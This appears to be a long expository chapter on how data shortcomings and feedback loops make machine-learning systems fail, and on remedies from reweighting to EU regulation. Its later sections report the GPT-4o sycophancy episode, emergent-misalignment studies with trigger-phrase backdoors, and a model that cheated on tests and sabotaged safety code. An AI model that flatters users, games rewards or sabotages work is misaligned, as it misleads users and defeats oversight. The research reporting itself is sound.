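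Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop, because people can phone the police from a district that has no patrols. If these reports are accurate and count as much as the patrols' own discoveries, the Oakland share settles at about 60% under the researchers' formula, only 3 percentage points too high. Runaway loops are therefore a greater danger for drug offences, which few people report, than for burglary.

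The researchers also propose a correction, in which a department that sends 90% of its patrols to one district discards 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. If 90 patrols in the first district and 10 in the second each find one crime, 9 records remain for each district. This is a form of importance weighting, so it could not help in the example with 111 and 10, where nobody ever visited the second district.

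All of this comes from mathematics and simulation. The main field evidence is a randomised trial of PredPol in Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the software did not significantly change the racial mix of arrests. Two of them had co-founded the company behind it. The trial compared the software with maps drawn by police analysts, who worked from similar records, so it could not detect a feedback loop common to both.

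### Predictions that change what they predict

In the example, patrols change only the records of crime, but predictions can also change the outcome itself, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift in response to a model's deployment. In an early version of this worry, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that any widely published economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field. Three scholars later replied that some forecast will still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

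Suppose an app predicts the delay on a bridge, and longer forecasts lead more drivers to avoid the bridge, which shortens the delay. If the app predicts $\theta$ minutes, the actual delay is $30 - 0.5\,\theta$. A forecast of 30 minutes therefore produces a delay of 15. If the app retrains on that result and predicts 15, the delay is 22.5. Further rounds give 18.75, then 20.6, approaching 20, the only forecast that equals the delay it produces. But if drivers react three times as strongly, so that the delay is $50 - 1.5\,\theta$, retraining moves the forecasts away from 20. A forecast of exactly 20 would still be correct, but a first forecast of 22 leads to delays of 17, 24.5 and 13.25, each further from 20 than the last.

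Juan Perdomo and colleagues turned this into a general theory in 2020. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Its performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[L(z;\theta)]$$

"Performative Prediction" calls a model stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The paper proves that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. In the bridge example, retraining leads to a stable model when the reaction is 0.5 but not when it is 1.5.

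A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Suppose a bank charges its ordinary interest rate to people whose predicted risk of default is below 10%, and twice that rate to everyone else. In one group of borrowers, 5% default at the ordinary rate and 20% at the double rate. A prediction of either 5% or 20% for this group will come true, because it determines the rate the group is charged. A bank that starts by predicting 20% will see that prediction confirmed every year, and no test of accuracy will favour predicting 5%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) generalises the old reply to Morgenstern by proving that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

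### When a harmful model becomes more accurate

In medicine, self-fulfilling predictions can cause deaths. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

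A hypothetical group of 100 patients can illustrate the effect on accuracy. Fifty have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other 50 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
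| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Ten more patients die within six months, and the model now looks better because the two groups differ more. Conversely, if a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them successfully, fewer of them have one, and the model's AUC can fall. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one.

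Checking calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match observed rates, also cannot show whether using a model harms patients. The model in the example would fail this check, since it predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But a model whose use saved lives would fail it too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain. In this case the retrained model would predict 20% and pass the check, but patients would keep dying at the higher rate.

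The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody, so they show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a realistic way the harm could persist. Suppose doctors withhold ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If ECMO improves enough that it could save some of these patients, new records will not show the improvement, because none of these patients receive the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomised trials that give only some doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

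### Models that learn from other models' output

Programs that generate text and pictures add to the web data that later programs learn from. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that successive models get worse when each is trained on the output of the one before. They tend to lose rare things first. Suppose each model learns from 10,000 texts by its predecessor, and one topic makes up 1 in 10,000 of them. A given sample then has a chance of about $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of missing the topic, and if it does, later models have nothing to relearn it from.

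Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The error rose with every generation when the stories each model generated replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

They explain this with simple linear models. If each generation replaces the data, each adds as much error as the first, so after $n$ generations the error is $n$ times as large. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ contributes only a fraction $1/i$ of the data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks by the square of that:

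$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original under replacement and less than 1.64 times the original under accumulation. A larger dataset alone does not stop the error from growing. If the newest model generates all the data, and the dataset grows as fast as under accumulation, the error is about 5 times the original after 100 generations and keeps rising.

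Keeping the original data prevents much of the damage, but not all of it. In models that generate faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories in the language experiment, so it did not start from human writing. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone, which is consistent with a factor of 1.64. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing, while the other result concerns models that stop improving as they get more data, which could happen even if the error does not keep growing.

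### The flattering chatbot

Companies also use people's reactions to a chatbot's answers to train it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Training makes the model more likely to give highly rewarded answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

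Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful one. Suppose, with invented scores, that the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If a first change makes user ratings 20% of the total, the candid answer still wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change of the same size raises that share to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

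A thumbs-up is a proxy label for a helpful answer, but it records how the user felt at the time. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its pre-release testing had the same weakness. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained to please them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on the quantitative results.

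This explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which calls it an early assessment. The company has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can affect its answers to questions unrelated to the new training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example praising the enslavement of humans by AI or giving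 dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

Models fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. The misbehavior therefore depended on the examples showing an assistant secretly harming the person it was helping, and not only on the flawed code. In another version of the training data, the code was flawed only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved often when a prompt contained the phrase and almost never otherwise, much like the models with poisoned training data.

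The insecure examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general". This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why training favours the broader rule in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), using models they had trained on bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its answers on other subjects. The general solution was more stable than the narrow one and fitted the training data with a smaller change to the parameters. On this account, broad misbehaviour results from simplicity bias, as does the preference for easy shortcuts.

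*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from an OpenAI team, reports a pattern of internal activity in affected models that was also strong when the model read the words of morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. The two explanations fit together, since a model that has read about many villains already has a simple way to represent one. The strengthening experiment is the better evidence because it changed the supposed cause directly.

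These results don't show that ordinary training often has such effects. Few real datasets are uniformly bad, as these examples were, and another model graded the answers. But the effect has appeared in more than one model. The version of Betley and colleagues' work published in *Nature* in January 2026 included rates of up to 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. A related effect has appeared without any deliberately harmful examples. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests went on to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere, which resembles the result with the security class.

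In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different training schedule could make a model learn the narrow rule instead. They found no convincing case of a model that fitted the narrow examples at least as well and behaved better in general, which supports the view that the broad rule is easier to learn. Some questions were affected much more than others, and the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. A developer might therefore be able to identify the most vulnerable topics in advance, but only from questions someone had thought to ask.

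## What better data can and cannot repair

A common response to failures like these is to call for more data. Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. Learned systems fail on cases that are missing from their training data or rare in them.
2. More data will supply those cases.
3. A system that has trained on those cases will handle them correctly.
4. So enough data will end the failures.

Many failures come from missing cases, as the experiment that deleted strong storms from FourCastNet's data showed. But the software that ranked patients by cost had thousands of records of sick Black patients, and Uber's one-second braking delay was a rule that engineers wrote. If the target is badly chosen, more records just make a model better at predicting the wrong thing. *Datasets* points out that extra, more diverse or cleaner data cannot "iron out" such a target.

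More data will supply the missing cases only if collected where those cases occur. Another 10,000 driving images from Arizona will show about as little snow as the first 10,000, and no dataset includes events that have not happened yet.

Even the right examples may not be enough to correct a model's errors. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error rate into three parts with different remedies. Error from having too few examples shrinks as more are added. Error from an overly simple model, like the single cut-off for the blood test, requires a different model. Error that remains because the inputs lack the information needed to predict the outcome requires better measurements.

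Suppose the obstacle detector trained on 500 night images and errs on 30% of night scenes. In 14% of scenes the camera records too little for any model to succeed, and the other 16 points shrink with the square root of the number of night images. (The figures are invented.)

| Night images in training | Error at night |
|---|---|
| 500 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 22% |
| 8,000 | 18% |
| 32,000 | 16% |

Halving the removable error takes four times as many images, so beyond a few thousand images the designers would probably do better to buy an infrared camera.

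### Counting rare examples more heavily

The cheapest remedy is importance weighting, which corrected the obstacle detector's test error earlier. Let $p(x)$ be how common an input is in the training data and $q(x)$ how common it is in deployment. The method multiplies the loss on each example by

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The weights work because $p(x)$ cancels out of the average:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,L(x)$$

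The left side is a weighted average over the training distribution, and the right side is the expected loss in deployment. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces this use of the method to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

Take 10,000 images, 95% from the day and 5% from the night, for a vehicle that drives half its hours in the dark. As before, the weights are about 0.53 for a day image and 10 for a night image. The weighted average now has the right mix, but half of it rests on 500 images. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, measure this cost with the effective sample size, given here as a number of examples:

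$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{9{,}500 \times 0.53^2 + 500 \times 10^2} \approx 1{,}900$$

If losses vary as much among the day images as among the night images, a new set of 950 day images and 950 night images would estimate the vehicle's error as precisely as the 10,000 weighted images.

The loss in effective sample size multiplies when several conditions shift. If rain and motorways are as under-represented as night, and the three conditions occur independently, the effective sample falls to $0.19^3 \times 10{,}000$, or about 69 images. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features can never increase the effective share of the sample. They recommend removing unnecessary features before calculating weights, but a designer who does this risks removing one that affects the right answer.

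Designers can also make the weights less extreme by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the effective sample in the day and night example rises to about 7,200, but night images then make up only 19% of the total weight instead of 50%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best compromise depends on unknown features of the problem, such as how severe the shift is.

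All of this assumes that somebody knows $q(x)$. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) says that weighting methods typically rely on a small labelled sample from the deployment setting, which is why researchers usually test them on shifts they have created. A model used at many hospitals has no single $q(x)$. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proposes targeting a typical patient population derived from a meta-analysis, but that population may still differ from the one at any particular hospital.

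Where $p(x)$ is zero, as for snow in a snowless collection, no weight helps.

Reweighting the training data can have little lasting effect on a large neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but after enough passes through the data most of the weighted networks behaved like unweighted ones. A network that fits every training image correctly does not have to make more errors on dogs to make fewer on cats, so there is no trade-off for the weights to change.

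A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of importance weighting, so the result depends on a setting with no obvious connection to the mix of cases in deployment. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained mathematically why the effect fades, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading in a small replication. Weights are still useful for correcting a test score, because that involves no fitting.

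### Collecting the missing cases

New examples help much more when the designers choose which kind to add. Adding 1,000 images in the same proportions as the existing data raises the effective sample size from 1,900 to 2,090, while adding 1,000 night images raises it to about 5,180.

The best-known evidence comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the sequel to *Gender Shades*. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three companies from the first audit and added two others. The table shows the error rate for darker-skinned women.

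| Company | First audit | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training data, but it had also changed its classifier, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data. All the companies also knew what kind of test to expect. Still, the contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publishing a specific failure leads a company to fix it.

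Collecting data to fill a gap requires knowing what is missing, which is easier for skin colour than for the size of a shop's cans. An opponent can also find new weaknesses after the known ones are repaired, as happened with KataGo. Some data would be unethical to collect, such as examples of people trapped under cars.

### Simulated data

A simulator can produce cases that nobody has recorded. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, turned ordinary hurricanes into storms like Sandy, which in 2012 turned sharply west and struck the US East Coast, a path unique in the record. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines equations of atmospheric motion with a learned correction. Training would adjust the model's parameters, but they kept those fixed and adjusted the starting weather:

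1. They ran a forecast from the real weather two to four days ahead.
2. They measured how far the result was from a very deep storm at the place where Sandy came ashore, and added penalties for large or unnatural changes to the starting weather.
3. They calculated how to change the starting weather to lower that total, and changed it slightly.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times.

In the unaltered forecast, Hurricane Fiona of 2022 ended near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa. In the altered forecast, it turned towards the mid-Atlantic coast and its pressure reached 919 hPa, well below Hurricane Sandy's 940 hPa. The method also worked on four other hurricanes. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size produced anything like the altered Fiona, so a random search would have needed far more computation.

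The realism of these storms is harder to judge. Hakim and Agrawal chose how strongly to penalize large changes to the starting weather, and the result depends on that choice. The altered Fiona reaches 896 hPa with no penalty and only 950 hPa when the penalty is ten times as strong. The method doesn't give the probability of such a storm. The model's grid is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and it put the real Fiona at 985 to 990 hPa for most of a period when the true figure was 930 to 935 hPa. Finer versions of the model, starting from the same altered weather, still produced a storm below 930 hPa, which is reassuring about the general pattern.

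Hakim and Agrawal suggest training a forecasting model on storms made this way, but nobody seems to have done it. Adding such storms to FourCastNet's censored data would show directly whether simulation can fill the gap.

Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for UNIDIR, explains why armies are interested in synthetic data. A high-flying drone photographs everything from above, so its pictures are of little use to a low-flying one. A simulator can draw the same tank from every angle and in any light, and it labels each picture automatically because the picture's contents are specified in advance. Deng cites a US Army experiment in which a detector trained on pictures taken from the ground did badly on people and vehicles seen from directly overhead, a gap that simulated pictures could help fill.

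Most synthetic data imitate an original dataset, but some come from independent knowledge, such as the physics of how a weighted die rolls. The difference matters when the original dataset is missing cases. SMOTE, a common technique for enlarging a rare class, creates new examples by blending existing ones. If none of a dataset's 500 night images shows a person in a dark coat, no blend of them is likely to show one properly. The weather model NeuralGCM could produce storms missing from the record because its equations hold for them too. Simulated data can add only what the simulator's makers knew or the original data contained.

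The main risk Deng describes is the "reality gap", meaning small differences between the simulation and the world that a model learns to exploit. This is a shortcut problem, and one remedy is to vary the simulator's quirks so that the model can't rely on them. Josh Tobin and colleagues (2017) gave simulated objects random colours, textures and lighting, and a network trained only on those images located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 cm. Their test used simple blocks, though, and a battlefield is far more complex. Deng also warns that synthetic data can amplify biases in the original data, and that too much of it makes a system worse.

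### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss. Group-robust training looks for the model $f$ whose loss is lowest in whichever group $g$ it serves worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(y,f(x)) \mid g\right]$$

In practice, the computer raises the weight of any group with a high loss as training proceeds. Sagawa and colleagues used this method on Waterbirds, where it needed a strong penalty on large parameters to work well. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy for blond men with a weak penalty was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7%. Byrd and Lipton found the same effect. Once a network fits all its training images, every group's training loss is close to zero, and none is clearly the worst.

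Designers also need to know which group each example belongs to. Creager tried to infer the groups from an ordinary model's mistakes. A model that has learned to rely on the background mostly misclassifies images with unusual backgrounds, so its errors can be used to identify the groups. On Waterbirds, training with these inferred groups worked almost as well as training with the true ones. But on coloured digits, the method failed when colour predicted the training labels less well than shape did, because the ordinary model had learned shape and its errors pointed to the wrong groups. A designer who does not know whether a shortcut exists cannot easily tell which case applies.

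A simpler repair is to refit only the network's last layer on balanced data. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson (2022) did this with a network trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, using a few hundred images with equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose to about 93%. The network had therefore already learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. The result is encouraging for designers who know which shortcut their network uses.

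### Looking for features that hold across settings

Training data from several places can expose a shortcut if the places differ. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 99% of cow and camel pictures from one country and 91% from another, while shape is right 90% of the time in both. Ordinary training produces a model that relies on the background, because it is the better cue in each country. Invariant training produces a model that relies on shape, because its relation to the label is the same in both. The shape-based model is less accurate in these two countries, but it avoids the errors that relying on the background would cause in a third country where the background is right only 20% of the time.

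This works only if the shortcut is more reliable in some of the available settings than in others. If the background had indicated the right answer 95% of the time in both countries, the data would contain no sign that it was unreliable. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski (2020) proved that, even in a simple linear model, a leading method for invariant learning can fail unless there are more settings than shortcut features. Few hospital groups have that many sites.

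By 2020 researchers had published many methods of this kind and reported steady gains. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared them in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using the same network and tuning effort for each. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average across seven image datasets. Much of the apparent progress had come from weak baselines and inconsistent testing.

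The WILDS project found much the same on more realistic data. In detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, models trained the ordinary way were right 70.3% of the time, while three methods designed for robustness scored between 59.5% and 68.4%. These scores vary a lot between training runs, so they do not show that the robust methods do harm, but they give no reason to use those methods there. Invariant training has a sound rationale and can work when a designer has built the shortcut into the data, as with coloured digits, but nobody has shown that it reliably finds the shortcuts in ordinary datasets.

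### Do scale and variety do better?

Large and varied training data have done more for robustness than any of these training methods, as CLIP's results on sketches and cluttered photographs showed. But CLIP's data came from the web and so already included many sketches. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much this mattered in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They sorted web pictures into photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, then trained CLIP models on tens of millions of photographs alone. These models did much worse on renditions than models whose training data included renditions. The researchers concluded that the apparent ability of web-trained models to generalise to new kinds of picture is largely an illusion.

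"Illusion" is a fair description of the science, but it understates the practical benefit a little. Someone who needs a program to recognise sketches is better off with a model trained on sketches, whether or not it extrapolates.

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025), by Piotr Teterwak and colleagues, supports the same reading. They divided standard test images by how well a large pretrained model already matched each one with its label. Recent robust methods did very well on the images that the model matched well, but every method struggled on the rest. Some of those images may just be hard, but the pattern suggests that recent gains come mostly from the pretraining.

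In results from 2026, WeatherNext Cyclones forecast strong storms well after training on thousands of real ones, while the best general models still answered easy visual questions inconsistently. Scale seems to help mainly by covering more of the world in training. It therefore helps least with events that no record contains and with private data, such as one hospital's scans, that is not on the web.

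### Remedies that leave the data alone

Documentation can stop people from using a dataset for the wrong purpose, though it does not change the data. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets", where a dataset's creators answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Listing the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital would have alerted any careful reader to the problem with the pneumonia detector. Creators often leave out such details. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those nobody had downloaded. There is little evidence on whether documentation prevents failures, and creators cannot document gaps they never noticed.

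Restricting where and when a system operates can work immediately. Keeping the vehicle with the obstacle detector in the depot at night would cut its error rate from 16% to 2%, but would also halve its working hours. Deng mentions an Israeli unmanned ground vehicle that operates autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which its makers could map in detail. Such restrictions require a reliable way to tell when conditions have changed. Nightfall is predictable, but Tesla's software had to detect glare from images that the glare had degraded.

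Monitoring is meant to detect problems after a model is released. Fernández-Narro and colleagues describe software that groups records by month or by hospital and scores how much the groups differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the share of day images fell from 95% to 50%, for example, the score would be 0.45. Calculating the score requires no labels, but the score cannot show whether the change did any harm. To check for harm, the software trains a model on each group and tests it on the others, which requires labels. Monitoring helps people discover failures sooner, but they must still retrain or withdraw the model.

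A system can also hand uncertain cases to people. If a mistake costs 50 times as much as a human check, the system should hand over every case where its confidence is below 98%, because the expected cost of a mistake is then greater than the cost of checking. In a breast-screening study, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained a program to decide when to rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to doctors. Compared with the British practice of having two doctors read each scan, the program cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced the doctors' workload by 66%. The study used records of past cases, so the doctors were not reacting to the system.

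Letting a model decline uncertain cases works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong, and a shortcut can make it confident instead. Erik Jones and colleagues (2020) found that this method usually raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and for some groups it lowered accuracy on the remaining cases. A Waterbirds network that confidently classifies any bird on land as a landbird will still mislabel waterbirds on land, because it won't decline those cases. Novelty detectors could catch some of these errors, within the limits already described.

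### Article 10 and a standard for cars

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data quality requirements for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. No large dataset is free of errors, but the Commission's summary on the same page omits the qualification and calls for error-free data.

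The article covers many of the problems that researchers have found. Developers must:

- state what they assume the data measure, which bears on proxies such as the cost of care
- look for gaps and decide how to address them
- take account of the places and conditions in which people will use the system
- examine the data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs, as in a feedback loop

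It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so much will depend on technical standards.

Those standards are late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, whenever the standards appear. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. This exemption is poorly suited to drift, because models that stay unchanged are the ones whose data go out of date.

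The same amendment moved the rules on sensitive personal data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which lets developers process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without recording people's ethnicity, developers often cannot check whether a system fails more often for one ethnic group. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the permission used to cover only developers of high-risk systems and now extends to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

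Cars mostly fall outside Article 10 because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles. The main international document on AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It covers harm from AI components that give inadequate outputs as well as from those that break down. Manufacturers who follow it are meant to treat a dataset much like any other safety-related part, by writing requirements for it, checking it against them, and maintaining it once the cars are on the road. The document is a specification, which ranks below a full ISO standard, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

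### Is bias mainly a data problem?

In June 2020, a Duke University program that sharpens blurred faces turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. The program relied on a network trained on mostly white faces. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and said that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Aleksander Madry has similarly remarked that models mirror their data.

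Timnit Gebru objected that biased datasets do not explain all the harm machine learning does. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, developed the technical side of that objection in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). Her main example is compression, which shrinks a network to fit on a phone. Even when the data stay the same, the designer's decision to compress can increase errors for groups that are rare in the data while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Hooker adds that designers often cannot get perfectly balanced data, because nobody can label every characteristic that might matter, so they should also change the parts of the system they control directly.

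The Obama picture is a test of LeCun's explanation. The artist Mario Klingemann used the same trained network with a different method of searching for a matching face, and got less white results. The network could therefore produce such faces, but the original program's search had not found them. The data may still have contributed, since a collection with more Black faces would probably have made them easier to find. LeCun soon listed a model's features, architecture, objective and deployment as further causes of bias.

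LeCun's view is supported by a good experiment in which Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia detectors on data with different disease rates, and Hooker's by one in which Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a model's last layer. The results are compatible because the effect of a skewed dataset depends on the model that learns from it. LeCun's view is most convincing when the data lack the necessary information, since no model design can recover it, while Hooker's is more convincing when the information is there but the model does not use it.

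Sometimes the best repair is to change what a system shows its users, rather than its data or model. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and *Datasets* describes how online translators used to turn a sentence about a doctor into "He is a doctor" and one about a nurse into "She is a nurse". Google changed its translator to show both versions. More training text could not have settled which version was right, because the Turkish sentence does not specify the person's gender.
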